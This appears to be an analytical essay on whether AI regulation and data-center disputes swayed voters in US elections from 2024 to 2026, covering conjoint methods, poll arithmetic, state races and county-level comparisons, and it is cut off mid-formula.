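In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two imaginary candidates shown side by side and described by features such as party, age, occupation, tax policy and position on AI. A computer draws each feature at random, and respondents repeat the task with new pairs. By comparing many choices, the researcher can work out whether the candidates' positions on AI affected people's choices, without asking respondents how their own minds would change.

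*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, the paper that introduced the standard measure, gave researchers a way to estimate each feature's effect while the others vary. The measure is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For a candidate who switches from a hands-off position on AI to supporting regulation, it is:

AMCE = E[Y(regulate, X, Z)] − E[Y(hands-off, X, Z)]

Y is 1 if a respondent chooses the candidate and 0 if not. X is the candidate's other features, Z is all the opponent's features, and E is the average over respondents and over the combinations of X and Z that the researcher allows. If the computer draws every feature independently and with equal odds, the estimate is the difference between two shares. For example, if respondents choose 54% of the candidates who support regulation and 46% of those who take a hands-off approach, the estimated AMCE is 8 percentage points.

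*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends interpreting this number as the change in a candidate's expected share of the vote. That is close to what a campaign wants to know, but the expected share is an average over the contests in the experiment. If half of those contests are between two candidates of the same party, AI will seem to matter more than it would in an ordinary general election.

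Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) argue in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the average marginal component effect (AMCE) should not be read as the preference of a majority. It can favor something most respondents oppose, even when they all choose rationally, because it combines how many people prefer something with how much it affects their choice.

An invented example with 100 voters shows how this can happen. The candidates differ only in party and position on AI, and all combinations are equally likely. Sixty voters prefer regulation, but they choose by party first and consider AI only when both candidates belong to the same party. The other 40 prefer a hands-off approach and choose by AI position first. If a candidate switches from hands-off to regulation, each of the 60 becomes 25 percentage points more likely on average to choose that candidate,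 and each of the 40 becomes 50 points less likely to. The effect on the 60 is smaller because AI affects their choice in only half the contests. The AMCE is 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50 = −5 points, even though 60% of voters prefer regulation.

The −5 estimate matters to a campaign seeking votes, because the switch would lose votes on average in those contests. It does not prove that most voters oppose regulation. For AI, the objection matters most if opponents of regulation care about it much more than supporters do. If the most committed voters also want regulation, the AMCE will match the direction of the majority's preference.

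Conjoint research on AI has concentrated on rules rather than candidates. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of regulatory proposals that varied in whether they favored innovation or safety, whether they left control with the government or with technology firms, and whether they worked at the national or the international level. Across all seven countries, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that favored safety than one that favored innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other features. The preference for safety in the United States was among the strongest of the seven countries, and left-right ideology did not shape preferences.

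The experiment is evidence that people still prefer safety when they have to weigh it against other features of a proposal, but every feature concerned AI. Respondents never had to accept a candidate from the other party, or one they disagreed with on abortion or taxes, to get safer AI, so the 12 points cannot be used to estimate votes.

A conjoint that varied candidates' positions on AI would make people face that choice. But it would show every respondent the AI position next to the candidate's party, while many real voters would never hear about that position. As in a factor question, naming AI also suggests that it should matter, and choosing an imaginary candidate has no consequences. The result would probably be closer to the effect on well-informed voters than to the effect on all voters.

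### Turning a stated effect into votes

Suppose a poll in an evenly divided House district finds that supporting AI regulation would make 45% of likely voters more likely to vote for a candidate and 15% less likely. The net effect is +30 points, but this is not a forecast of the candidate's margin, because it can include people who are only expressing approval. To estimate how many votes the position could gain, a campaign has to separate them from people who could change their vote.

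Past votes give a rough starting point for estimating how many voters could vote either way. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute (2026), 95% of Democrats who had voted for president in 2024 said they had chosen Harris, and 94% of Republicans said they had chosen Trump. Suppose a hypothetical district has 1,000 voters, of whom 750 are partisans and 250 are independents. If about 5% of the partisans and a third of the independents could vote either way, the district has about 120 open voters. In this example, the other 880 are evenly divided between the candidates. The numbers below are invented, but they add up to the poll result.

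| Voters | More likely | Less likely | No difference | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 committed to the candidate | 290 | 20 | 130 | +270 |
| 440 committed to the opponent | 100 | 120 | 220 | −20 |
| 120 open to either | 60 | 10 | 50 | +50 |
| All 1,000 | 450 | 150 | 400 | +300 |

The candidate's existing supporters account for 270 of the net 300, but the candidate already has their votes. Among voters who have not committed to a candidate, 60 like the position and 10 dislike it.

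Some of the 60 would have voted for the candidate anyway. If open voters otherwise split evenly, the position can win over only 30 of them, and it can lose only 5 of the 10 who dislike it. The candidate would gain 25 votes, moving from 50% to 52.5%, if every open voter heard about the position and acted on it. If 40% of them heard about it and half of those let it decide their vote, the gain would fall to 5 votes in 1,000. In that case, the stated net of +30 would correspond to a gain of half a percentage point in vote share, or a one-point lead over the opponent.

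That gain would decide almost no races except tied ones. The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. With twice as many open voters answering in the same proportions, the gain would double to a full point. It would be a quarter of a point if only one open voter in ten both heard about the position and acted on it. The calculation also assumes that the opponent takes the other side, which may be uncommon, since Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. If both candidates promise regulation, the advantage disappears. The effect could be larger if the position also persuaded supporters to vote who would otherwise have stayed home.

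Pollsters could replace some of the invented numbers with measured ones. In January 2026, Echelon Insights (2026) recorded whether voters would definitely or probably support a party's candidate for Congress or only leaned that way. If pollsters asked this before a question about AI and reported the AI answers separately for each group, readers could see how much of a net effect came from people who had not firmly decided.

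In a primary, where the candidates share a party, the relevant voters would be the 440 whom the general-election calculation set aside. In the example, they favor the pro-regulation position by 290 to 20. Toscano and Stone likewise note that challenges from the right in Republican primaries may be most potent in red states. A Republican there who supports preemption might therefore have more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat in November, provided that the challenger opposes preemption and primary voters hear about it.

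## AI in the elections of 2024 and 2025

Polls about hypothetical candidates measure how people expect to vote. Voters had two chances to act on concern about AI before the 2026 midterms, in the 2024 presidential election and in a handful of state contests in November 2025.

### The 2024 presidential election

People who called 2024 the first "AI election" were referring to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio generated by AI. Tech Brew's *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* describes a few widely reported incidents, including a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice, but reports no clear evidence that they swayed voters. OpenAI said that it had shut down more than 20 influence operations and that they had not gained much traction. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, wrote that people had used AI maliciously in most major elections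 that year, but that the evidence showed no measurable effect on any result.

Whether the government should regulate AI companies got much less attention than deepfakes did, even though the parties disagreed about it. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on his first day in office. But the moderators of the two presidential debates did not ask about regulating AI, and Harris mentioned AI only as a race that the United States should win.

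The main surveys of 2024 voters can't show how many people based their vote on AI policy. The national exit poll had voters choose among democracy, the economy, abortion, immigration and foreign policy. AP VoteCast, a separate survey for the Associated Press, offered a longer list that also left out AI. Anyone who chose a candidate because of AI policy would have had to pick a different issue.

Data centers were also a minor subject, even in places that had many. Eugene Vindman, a Democrat, won a U.S. House seat in 2024 in a Virginia district that includes part of Prince William County, which had 39 operating data centers by 2026. According to E&E News' *Virginia girds for data center-focused House races*, he was cautious on the issue in that campaign, noting both the economic benefits and the environmental costs.

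### The governors' races in Virginia and New Jersey

By the autumn of 2025, electricity bills had become a campaign issue in the only two states electing governors that year, and candidates in both connected the bills to data centers.

In Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, the Democrat Abigail Spanberger beat the Republican Winsome Earle-Sears by 57.6% to 42.2%. Spanberger wanted data center developers to pay their "fair share" of the cost of new power infrastructure, and would ask the legislature to require it if state regulators did not. VPM News' *How do data centers figure into Virginia's 2025 elections?* (2025) noted that she did not say exactly what a fair share was. Earle-Sears wanted more power from every source, including coal, gas and nuclear, and accused Spanberger of relying on solar and wind. They argued about how to supply the electricity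 and who should pay for it, not about what AI systems should be allowed to do.

According to KFF's *What the Election Results Tell Us about the Economy* (2025), 48% of Virginia voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the state, and about one in five named health care. The exit poll results Good Morning America published did not list data centers among the top issues. National politics also mattered to voters. About six in ten said that federal government cuts had affected their family's finances, and these voters backed Spanberger by more than two to one. Roughly half of all voters strongly disapproved of Trump, and almost all of them voted for Spanberger.

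In New Jersey, the Democrat Mikie Sherrill beat the Republican Jack Ciattarelli by about 14 points. Before the vote, Good Morning America (2025) reported that electricity rates there had jumped by 17% to 20% over the summer and that Sherrill said she would declare a state of emergency to freeze further increases. She also supported making data centers help pay for the power grid. According to Good Morning America, Ciattarelli focused on taxes and promised to cut the state's personal and corporate rates.

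A pre-election survey suggested that the promise to freeze rates would help Sherrill. Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *Nearly Unanimous, Voters Say Cost of Living, Taxes and Economy* (2025) reported that New Jersey voters were most likely to support candidates who would ensure affordable utility rates. In the exit poll, about six in ten voters called electricity costs a major problem where they lived, but they split roughly evenly between the two candidates. Sherrill won 57% of the total vote, so she must have won about two-thirds of the remaining voters, who were less troubled by electricity costs.

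Without the promised freeze, Sherrill might have lost the voters who were angry about electricity instead of splitting them with Ciattarelli. New Jersey's departing governor was a Democrat, which gave people unhappy with conditions in the state a reason to vote Republican. Ciattarelli won nearly six in ten of those who rated the state's economy as not so good or poor. The exit poll can't settle whether the promise helped, because pollsters asked voters whether electricity costs were a problem, not whether Sherrill's plan had affected their vote. About seven in ten voters called property taxes, which had nothing to do with AI, a major problem, and they also split about evenly.

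### The Georgia Public Service Commission

Georgia's Public Service Commission regulates what Georgia Power, the state's only privately owned utility, charges its 2.3 million customers. In November 2025, the Democrats Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson defeated two Republican commissioners, each with nearly 63% of the vote. No Democrat had won a statewide election for a state-level office in Georgia since 2006, according to *Georgia Democrats win big over GOP incumbents* (Amy, 2025).

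The campaign was mainly about household power bills, though data centers were also part of it. Georgia Power had raised bills six times in recent years, and a typical residential customer was paying more than $175 a month. Amy attributes the increases to natural gas costs and construction projects, including two nuclear reactors. Tim Echols, one of the defeated Republicans, said the Democrats had done a good job of "focusing everything on that power bill." On data centers, Hubbard complained that technology companies were getting "sweetheart deals" while residents paid much higher rates, and TIME's *Alicia Johnson* (2026) describes Johnson as wanting data centers to pay their own costs.

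Republicans called the result a fluke of low turnout, which was only 30% of the previous year's presidential level. City elections in Atlanta and elsewhere had brought Democrats to the polls on the same day. That can't fully explain the result, because the Democrats also won Columbia County, a suburban county near Augusta that Trump had carried 62% to 37%. Low turnout could have contributed there too, if Trump's supporters were more likely to stay home.

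Of the three states, Georgia has the best evidence that electricity prices affected how people voted. The commissioners mostly regulate utilities, so voters had fewer other reasons, apart from party, to choose between the candidates. But the evidence about voters' motives is weaker than in the governors' races. The AP Voter Poll interviewed more than 17,000 people in New Jersey, Virginia, California and New York City (Boak, Sanders and Thomson-Deveaux, 2025, *Economy remains top concern for voters in 2025 election*), but it did not cover Georgia.

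### A Virginia race fought over data centers

Virginia also elected all 100 members of its House of Delegates, the lower chamber of its legislature. In the 30th District, northwest of Washington, D.C., the Democrat John McAuliff campaigned almost entirely on data centers and protecting farmland, according to Heatmap's *This Virginia Election Was a Warning for Data Centers*. He beat the Republican incumbent, Geary Higgins, by 849 votes, or 1.9 percentage points.

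McAuliff saw an opportunity that his own pollsters had missed, and he had to convince them to ask about data centers (Frazier and McAuliff 2026, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*). His first television advertisement attacked Higgins for taking money from data center interests, and a post announcing it called the centers' power use "a tax on Virginians through their energy bills" (Graham, *Getting to know*). Higgins did not defend the industry. His campaign website, *Re-Elect Delegate Geary Higgins*, said that he had never pushed data centers and was working to make them pay their way. Because both candidates claimed to be on their side, voters who opposed data centers had to decide which one to believe.

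The margin was so small that any of several factors could have decided the race. McAuliff spent $3.2 million to Higgins's $1.3 million, according to VPAP's *John Chilton McAuliff*, a campaign finance record. Heatmap also points to federal job cuts in the region, an unpopular president and McAuliff's name, which is nearly identical to former governor Terry McAuliffe's. Explaining his win in WTOP's *Democrats celebrate gains in Prince William, Loudoun after House of Delegates wins* (2025), McAuliff said he had focused on common ground and affordability.

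If data centers gave McAuliff an unusual advantage, he should have improved on Harris's 2024 result by more than Democrats did in other districts, though this is a rough check. Democrats took 13 seats from Republicans in 2025, five of them in districts Trump had carried.

| District | 2024 presidential margin | 2025 delegate margin | Shift toward Democrats, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30th (McAuliff) | Trump +1.2 | Democrat +1.9 | 3.1 |
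| 69th | Trump +1.6 | Democrat +3.3 | 4.9 |
| 66th | Trump +2.4 | Democrat +4.4 | 6.8 |
| 64th | Trump +1.9 | Democrat +6.5 | 8.4 |
| 41st | Trump +2.9 | Democrat +6.7 | 9.6 |

McAuliff had the smallest shift of the five, despite running the campaign best known for opposing data centers. He might have lost without the issue, since Higgins may have been a stronger opponent than the other Republicans. The comparison also includes only seats that Democrats won, and developers were proposing data centers across much of the state, so the districts don't divide neatly into those with and without a dispute. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that the issue helped McAuliff beyond what Democrats were gaining anyway.

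In the 22nd District, in Prince William County, the Republican incumbent Ian Lovejoy had written a bill to restrict where developers could put data centers. It died in a subcommittee, and the Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar one. Lovejoy lost by nearly 10 points, in a district Harris had won by less than one, to a Democrat who also promised stricter scrutiny. Chris Miller, who runs a local conservation group, suggested to Heatmap that voters may have punished Lovejoy for failing to deliver. But if a win for one critic of data centers and a loss for another both count as evidence that the issue sways voters, it's hard to see what result would count against that claim. The simpler explanation is that Lovejoy lost because Republicans did badly that year.

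A better study would compare precincts near planned data centers with similar ones farther away, before and after the plans became public. This comparison would capture anger about noise, land and water, but it could miss anger about electricity bills. New Jersey and Virginia belong to the same 13-state electricity market, so data centers in Virginia can raise prices for people in New Jersey who don't live near one.

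### Whether the results were a backlash against AI

Journalists drew different conclusions from these contests. Storrow (2025), in *How rising energy prices fueled Democratic victories*, called them "the electricity election." Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, thought data centers had resonated with voters in all three states, but acknowledged that no exit polls showed whether voters had them in mind. Niquette and Cook (2025), in *AI is powering Trump’s economy, but American voters are getting worried*, saw signs of an AI backlash.

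Each of these claims requires more evidence than the one before. An electricity election requires only that voters were angry about their bills. For data centers to have mattered through prices, voters must also have blamed them for the bills, and many blamed something else. In September 2025, Emerson College Polling's *Jersey Voters Blame Governor, Utility Companies for Utility Costs* (2025) found that New Jersey voters blamed their governor and the utilities. Experts also disagreed about the cause. VPM News cites research suggesting that large new customers can reduce price increases by sharing the cost of the grid, although household rates have risen faster than industrial ones. A backlash against AI would also require voters to object to the technology itself, which the exit poll results do not measure.

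General discontent explains much of the outcome without any of these steps. Virginia has elected a governor from the party that did not hold the White House in every election since 1977 except one, and polls had Spanberger about 10 points ahead before election day. WHYY's *Voters in Virginia and New Jersey send a message* attributes the Republican losses to economic concerns that voters now associated with Trump. In *It's not about inflation or the economy* (Ma, 2025), the pollster Frank Luntz blamed the price of everyday life, including housing, health care, food and fuel. Electricity is also an everyday expense, so the explanations overlap. Data centers may have added to a Democratic win that would have happened anyway.

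The public had also not yet turned firmly against data centers. Goldman cites a September 2025 poll in which only 44% of Americans would welcome one nearby as a sign that critics had the upper hand. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes a Heatmap poll from the same month, also with 44% in support, as an even split. A POLITICO poll cited by E&E News shows that the share of adults opposed to a data center near their home later rose from 28% in January 2026 to 41% in July. Assuming that voters in 2025 felt as they did in 2026 would therefore exaggerate the issue's role in the 2025 elections.

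The case that data centers influenced votes is stronger in local elections, where an unpopular president explains less of the result. Bisnow's *Data Center Opponent Wins Key Virginia Election* reported that Bob Weir, a Republican who opposed such development, easily won the Prince William County seat of a supervisor who had resigned over involvement in a huge data center project. A local campaigner told Fortune (2025) that by late 2025 candidates of both parties there treated opposition to data centers as a requirement for running. The mayor of Lordstown, Ohio, told Niquette and Cook that four council elections in November 2025 had been decided by whether candidates opposed data center projects. These are judgments by people involved in the disputes, not measurements, and the complaints they describe are about land, water and power bills.

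### Elections in other democracies

Parties elsewhere also included AI in their platforms. Britain's Labour Party, which won the July 2024 general election, promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Lee Jae-myung, who won South Korea's 2025 presidential election, promised large public investment in AI. Neither victory is evidence that voters wanted what the winner offered on AI. Labour's pledge was one line in a long manifesto, and the party was running against Conservatives who had governed for 14 years. South Koreans were replacing a president whom the top court had removed for declaring martial law.

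## Whether AI changed votes for candidates in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Three days after the election, with some states still counting, *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) put the party at 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats. Democrats had won 215 House seats in 2024, so they gained more than 40.

After a landslide, any issue on which the winning party held the more popular position can look like a cause of its victory. Many Democrats attacked data centers, which most voters disliked, and Democrats won. One could use the same reasoning to attribute the victory to grocery prices, corruption or the war in Iran.

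### Two readings of the result

The day after the vote, Christian Britschgi argued in Reason that the midterms had been a data center election after all. A majority of voters had told exit pollsters that AI data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and towns had voted against data centers in nearly all of the local ballot measures. Voters angry about data centers could also punish Trump, whom Britschgi describes as perhaps the only national politician who still praised the centers. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Trump had written in August that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor."

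Britschgi acknowledges one finding that counts against his argument. Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. He suggests that Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, so opposing data centers no longer set a Democrat apart. If he is right, the issue hurt Republicans everywhere through their association with Trump, and comparing races would miss most of the damage. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new message, which would make the ads look ineffective even if they worked.

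Britschgi says it would be silly to credit the landslide to data centers alone when Republicans were unpopular on almost everything. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), four survey researchers who work on the University of Massachusetts poll wrote only that Republicans' connections with an unpopular industry may have contributed to their losses, a weaker claim than the headline's.

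Shakeel Hashim, who writes about AI policy for the newsletter Transformer, reached a different conclusion in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). He argued that AI played a role but did not decide people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. The breadth of the result supports him. Democrats won in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina and came close in Mississippi, and a shift across so many different states suggests a national cause, such as an unpopular president. Many voters also heard little about AI policy from the groups most interested in it. In *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, Curi (2026) reported that the super PACs of the two main AI camps had spent money in nearly 50 races on ads that largely avoided AI.

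Lundry (2026) argues in *Data Center Doldrums* that prices decided the election and that data centers were the part of the price problem people could see and vote against. In NBC's exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, compared with 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran, 73% for immigration enforcement, and 56% for AI and data centers.

Lundry also describes an experiment on question wording. A few days before the election, the polling firm TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters, randomly split into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some." It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, following up only with people who said yes, and 33% reported an influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and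 had an interest in a low number, but because voters were assigned randomly, the two halves should have held similar views. The 24-point gap must therefore come from the questions, which suggests that many voters call data centers a factor mainly because a pollster has assumed they were one.

Even the 33% figure can't show how many people would have voted differently if the issue had never come up, which is the question Britschgi and Hashim disagree on.

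### How opponents of data centers voted

In the exit polls, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community. According to Lundry, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed. CBS News reported that most opponents backed Democratic candidates and concluded that the opposition had benefited Democrats. It also reported that most Republicans opposed a nearby data center but voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

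A cross-tabulation, a table that breaks down one survey answer by another, can show that opponents of data centers leaned Democratic but not that their opposition was the reason, because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers in the first place. A simplified electorate of 300 voters shows how large a gap party alone can produce. The opposition rates are real, and the Democratic and Republican votes follow the party loyalty in ABC News' results, with every disloyal Republican counted as a Democratic vote. The equal party sizes and the 60% figure for independents' votes are invented.

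| Party | Voters | Oppose a nearby data center | Vote Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 100 | 87% | 98% |
| Independents | 100 | 78% | 60% |
| Republicans | 100 | 62% | 7% |

If opponents of data centers voted exactly like everyone else in their party, the issue would change no votes. About 136 of the 227 opponents (60%) would still vote Democratic, compared with about 29 of the other 73 voters (39%). An analyst who saw that 21-point gap might conclude that data centers had won the election for Democrats, even though the issue had no effect.

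Comparing data center opponents with other voters in the same party would remove this problem but create a smaller one. A lifelong Republican who turned against the party over a data center might now tell a pollster that he is an independent, so his vote would not be counted as a Republican defection. Committed Democrats may also have adopted their candidates' opposition to data centers.

Most Republicans who opposed a nearby data center still voted for their party's House candidate. Among Republicans, 62% opposed one and only 7% failed to vote for the party's candidate. Even if all of that 7% were opponents, at least 55% of Republicans both opposed a data center and voted for the party's candidate, which is about 89% of Republican opponents. Some may have cared more about other issues, and some may have had a Republican candidate who also opposed data centers.

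If Republicans were a third of the electorate and the remaining 7% of them all switched to Democrats because of data centers, they would have moved the national margin by almost five points, since each switch costs one side a vote and gives the other side one. But 7% is close to normal. Some partisans defect in every election, and about the same share of Republican voters said they had not chosen Trump in 2024. Any large effect of data centers on candidate races would have had to come mostly from independents, from people who had stopped calling themselves Republicans, or from Republicans who stayed home.

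### Newsweek's count of defeated Republicans

Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard rates each member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) says the ratings are based on voting records, bill sponsorships and public statements. The day after the election, Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost, or 87%, were boosters. It concluded that the lawmakers most in favor of speeding up AI adoption were the most likely to lose.

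That conclusion requires knowing the share of boosters among Republicans who could have lost but didn't, which the article doesn't give. For example, if 60 House Republicans held competitive seats, 52 of them were boosters, and half of each group lost, the defeated would be 26 boosters and 4 others. Boosters would make up 87% of the losers, the same as in Newsweek's count, even though being a booster made no difference to anyone's chances.

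The missing share determines how surprising 13 out of 15 is. The percentages in the first column below are invented, and the other two columns show what would happen if views on AI were unrelated to who lost.

| Boosters among Republicans in competitive seats | Expected boosters among 15 losers | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 0.4% |
| 70% | 10.5 | 13% |
| 80% | 12 | 40% |
| 90% | 13.5 | 82% |

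Newsweek's result would be remarkable if only half of the vulnerable Republicans were boosters, but ordinary if four in five were. The published averages suggest that boosters were common in the party, at least on data centers, where Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64, on the booster side of the scale, and Democrats averaged 1.97. NOTUS also attempted to classify all of Congress, in *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, and its results were "strikingly partisan." But Newsweek found the parties close on the other four subjects it scored, and an average doesn't show how many members scored high enough to count as boosters.

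Members' voting records show how easily this kind of comparison misleads. The Center for American Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group, counted how often Republicans sided with Trump. *The Trump Scorecard* (Koronowski, 2025) found that 89% of Republicans in Congress had done so on every vote the group counted. Ragland's *Vulnerable Congressional Republicans March in Lockstep as Trump's Net Disapproval Skyrockets* put the share at more than 75% among House Republicans in the most competitive seats. If three-quarters of the defeated members had perfect records of siding with Trump, that would not be evidence of whether loyalty led to their defeat, because about the same share of all House Republicans in the most competitive seats had such records. Defeated members should be compared with Republicans in competitive seats because, as the difference between the two shares shows, that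 group may differ from the party as a whole.

Newsweek also counted early. Its 15 defeated incumbents were probably only some of the eventual total, since Democrats gained more than 40 seats, although some of those came from Republicans who weren't running again. News organizations tend to call lopsided races and races in fast-counting states first. None of the 13 boosters Newsweek named was from California, which takes weeks to count its mail ballots. Several already held vulnerable seats. Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa had won by fewer than 1,000 votes in 2024 and would have been in danger in any good year for Democrats, regardless of her views on AI.

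Newsweek's Senate figures are inconsistent. It reports that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent," had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. The 60% may include Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom Newsweek mentions as a third case because of the AI industry money behind her, not because of her score. One of the two may also not have been a senator, since Newsweek names Ashley Hinson of Iowa among the boosters who lost Senate races, and she entered hers as a member of the House.

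Other lists of results have the same gap. Slade, Stockton and colleagues wrote in *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (2026), for the progressive media group More Perfect Union, that candidates who backed data center moratoriums won at all levels of government. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) pointed to Democrats with hard-line positions who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Both describe the winners accurately, but Democrats won nearly everywhere that year, so a list of Democratic winners who favored almost any policy would be long.

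### South Carolina's Senate race

The Senate race in South Carolina is harder to explain by the national mood alone. Annie Andrews, a Democratic pediatrician, beat Graham, the Republican interim senator, in a state that Trump carried by about 18 points in 2024. The candidates also disagreed openly about data centers, so voters had the clear choice that Britschgi thinks was missing elsewhere.

Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" in her ads and on a campaign website. The website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), quotes Graham saying "I just said I'm for data centers." It accuses her of backing nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for the industry, warns of higher electricity and water bills, and describes a super PAC with Silicon Valley donors that had spent more than $1.1 million on the race. It also mentions Spartanburg residents who had gone to court over a data center project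 worth almost $3 billion. In WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews' victory in South Carolina* (2026), Andrews called for a two-year moratorium on new data centers and for local control, saying "If a community says no, the answer is no." Graham supported expansion and argued that the industry was important for America's technological competitiveness.

Preston Stegall, a creative professional in Rock Hill, told WSOC TV that worry about what AI could mean for his work drove him to the polls. It is unknown how many people voted for this reason, or how many of them would otherwise have stayed home or voted for Graham.

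Raw Story's *Stunning upset in deep red South Carolina* (2026) reported on election night that Andrews led by about 51% to 47%, with roughly 86% of the expected vote counted. That is a swing of about 22 points from Trump's 2024 margin. Other Republican states also had large swings.

| Race | Trump's 2024 margin | 2026 result | Swing toward Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | 18 points | Democrat ahead by about 4 | About 22 points |
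| Mississippi Senate | 23 points | Nearly tied the next morning | About 23 points |
| Ohio Senate | 11 points | Democrat won by about 5 | About 16 points |
| Texas governor | 14 points | Democrat won | At least 14 points |

Mississippi, another Deep South state that usually elects Republicans, is the closest match to South Carolina, and on the incomplete count it had swung by about as much. If the campaign against "Data Center Darline" had shifted the vote by many points, South Carolina should have swung further. Ohio's swing was smaller, even though the Democrat there, Sherrod Brown, ran ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio." However, data centers were an issue in all of these states. In Texas, the winner, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to halt new data center approvals. The candidates also differed in quality and in how well known they were, which can easily account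 for several points.

A comparison within South Carolina is more favorable to Andrews's message. FITSNews' *Annie Andrews' Upset Win* (2026) notes that Republicans won all seven of the other statewide offices on the same ballot, so something specific to the Senate race must have helped Andrews. Data centers are one possibility. Another is Graham herself, since FITSNews attributes the upset partly to widespread dissatisfaction with her among Republicans. She also had little time to win them over. Statehouse Report's *SHR 25.32* (2026) describes a special primary for the seat on August 11, less than three months before the general election.

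FITSNews also credits a surge in Black turnout. Andrews received 15,260 more votes than Kamala Harris had in 2024, although 511,569 fewer South Carolinians cast ballots. So the number of ballots without a vote for the Democrat fell by about 527,000, and many people who had voted for Trump evidently stayed home or switched. The Democratic strategist Wyeth Ruthven, whose analysis FITSNews used, thinks Andrews benefited from both strong Democratic turnout and support from persuadable Republicans and independents, especially in rural counties. Anger about data centers could have contributed to any of these changes, but the vote totals don't show whether it did.

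Even if the ads changed votes, concern about AI may not have been the reason, because the ads combined several complaints. Newsweek describes them as presenting Graham as the president's puppet, who cared more about promoting his data center than about reducing the cost of living. Voters could have responded to the complaints about bills, Trump or industry money without having any view on data centers, let alone on the risks of AI. To separate the effects of these complaints, a campaign would have had to randomly assign voters to see different versions of the ad.

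### Comparing places near data centers with places farther away

If data centers changed votes, the change should be larger near them. The conservative AI safety group Humans First tested this with election returns from 1,540 counties in 16 states. According to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026), counties with large data centers shifted 2.2 percentage points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same states. The pattern appeared in 14 of the 16 states and in 25 of the 27 races for governor or senator.

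However, companies need land, power lines and fast internet connections, so they often choose counties at the edge of growing metropolitan areas, which may have moved toward Democrats for other reasons. The consistency across 27 races is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the same counties voted in both a governor's race and a Senate race, and whatever else distinguishes those counties would affect both results.

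Humans First partly addressed this problem by looking only at counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points. Those with large data centers still shifted 2.1 points further than comparable counties without projects. In counties where developers had only proposed one, the gap was 1.1 points after the group adjusted for past voting, recent voting trends, population size, racial and ethnic makeup, and whether the county was rural or urban. The 1.1-point figure is the most credible, because of these adjustments and because a proposed data center can't yet have changed who lives in a county or how much they earn. The group's memo describes its findings as an association, not proof that data centers caused the shift. Humans First campaigns on AI, so independent replication would be valuable.

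In the same analysis, Republican vote totals fell by an additional 1.1% in the deep-red counties with large data centers, while Democratic totals did not change significantly. That would fit Republicans staying home, since Republicans who switched to Democrats would have added to the Democratic total. But in a county that normally votes 65% to 35% for Republicans, losing 1.1% of the Republican votes narrows the margin by only about half a point. The rest of the 2.1-point gap would have to come from extra Democratic votes too few or too uneven to be statistically significant, or from differences between the two calculations.

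The effect would be modest even if data centers caused the whole gap. If half of a state's voters lived in counties that shifted an extra 2.2 points, the state would shift by 1.1 points. That could decide a race as close as Mississippi's, but not a four-point race like South Carolina's or a five-point race like Ohio's. However, county comparisons can miss a wider effect, such as anger about power bills or a response to the "Data Center Darline" ads, which voters all over South Carolina could see. An effect that is the same everywhere disappears when researchers subtract one county's shift from another's, and Britschgi's argument depends on this kind of effect.

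The Economist found a larger gap over shorter distances. In a passage quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Data Centers*, the magazine reported in October 2026 that Americans living within two kilometers of a data center site were about six percentage points more likely to support Democrats than those farther away. Six months earlier there had been no such difference. This change is stronger evidence than a single comparison, because a lasting difference between the groups, such as income or education, would have shown up in the earlier polls too. The polls measured support before the election rather than votes, though, and few people live that close to a data center site. Developers also kept announcing projects, so the makeup of the group counted as living nearby may have changed between the two periods.

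### Studies that could measure the effect on votes

A before-and-after comparison, which could have tested the 2025 results in Virginia, would also improve on the county study. In its standard form, called difference-in-differences, the estimate is:

Effect = (H2026 − H2022) − (C2026 − C2022)

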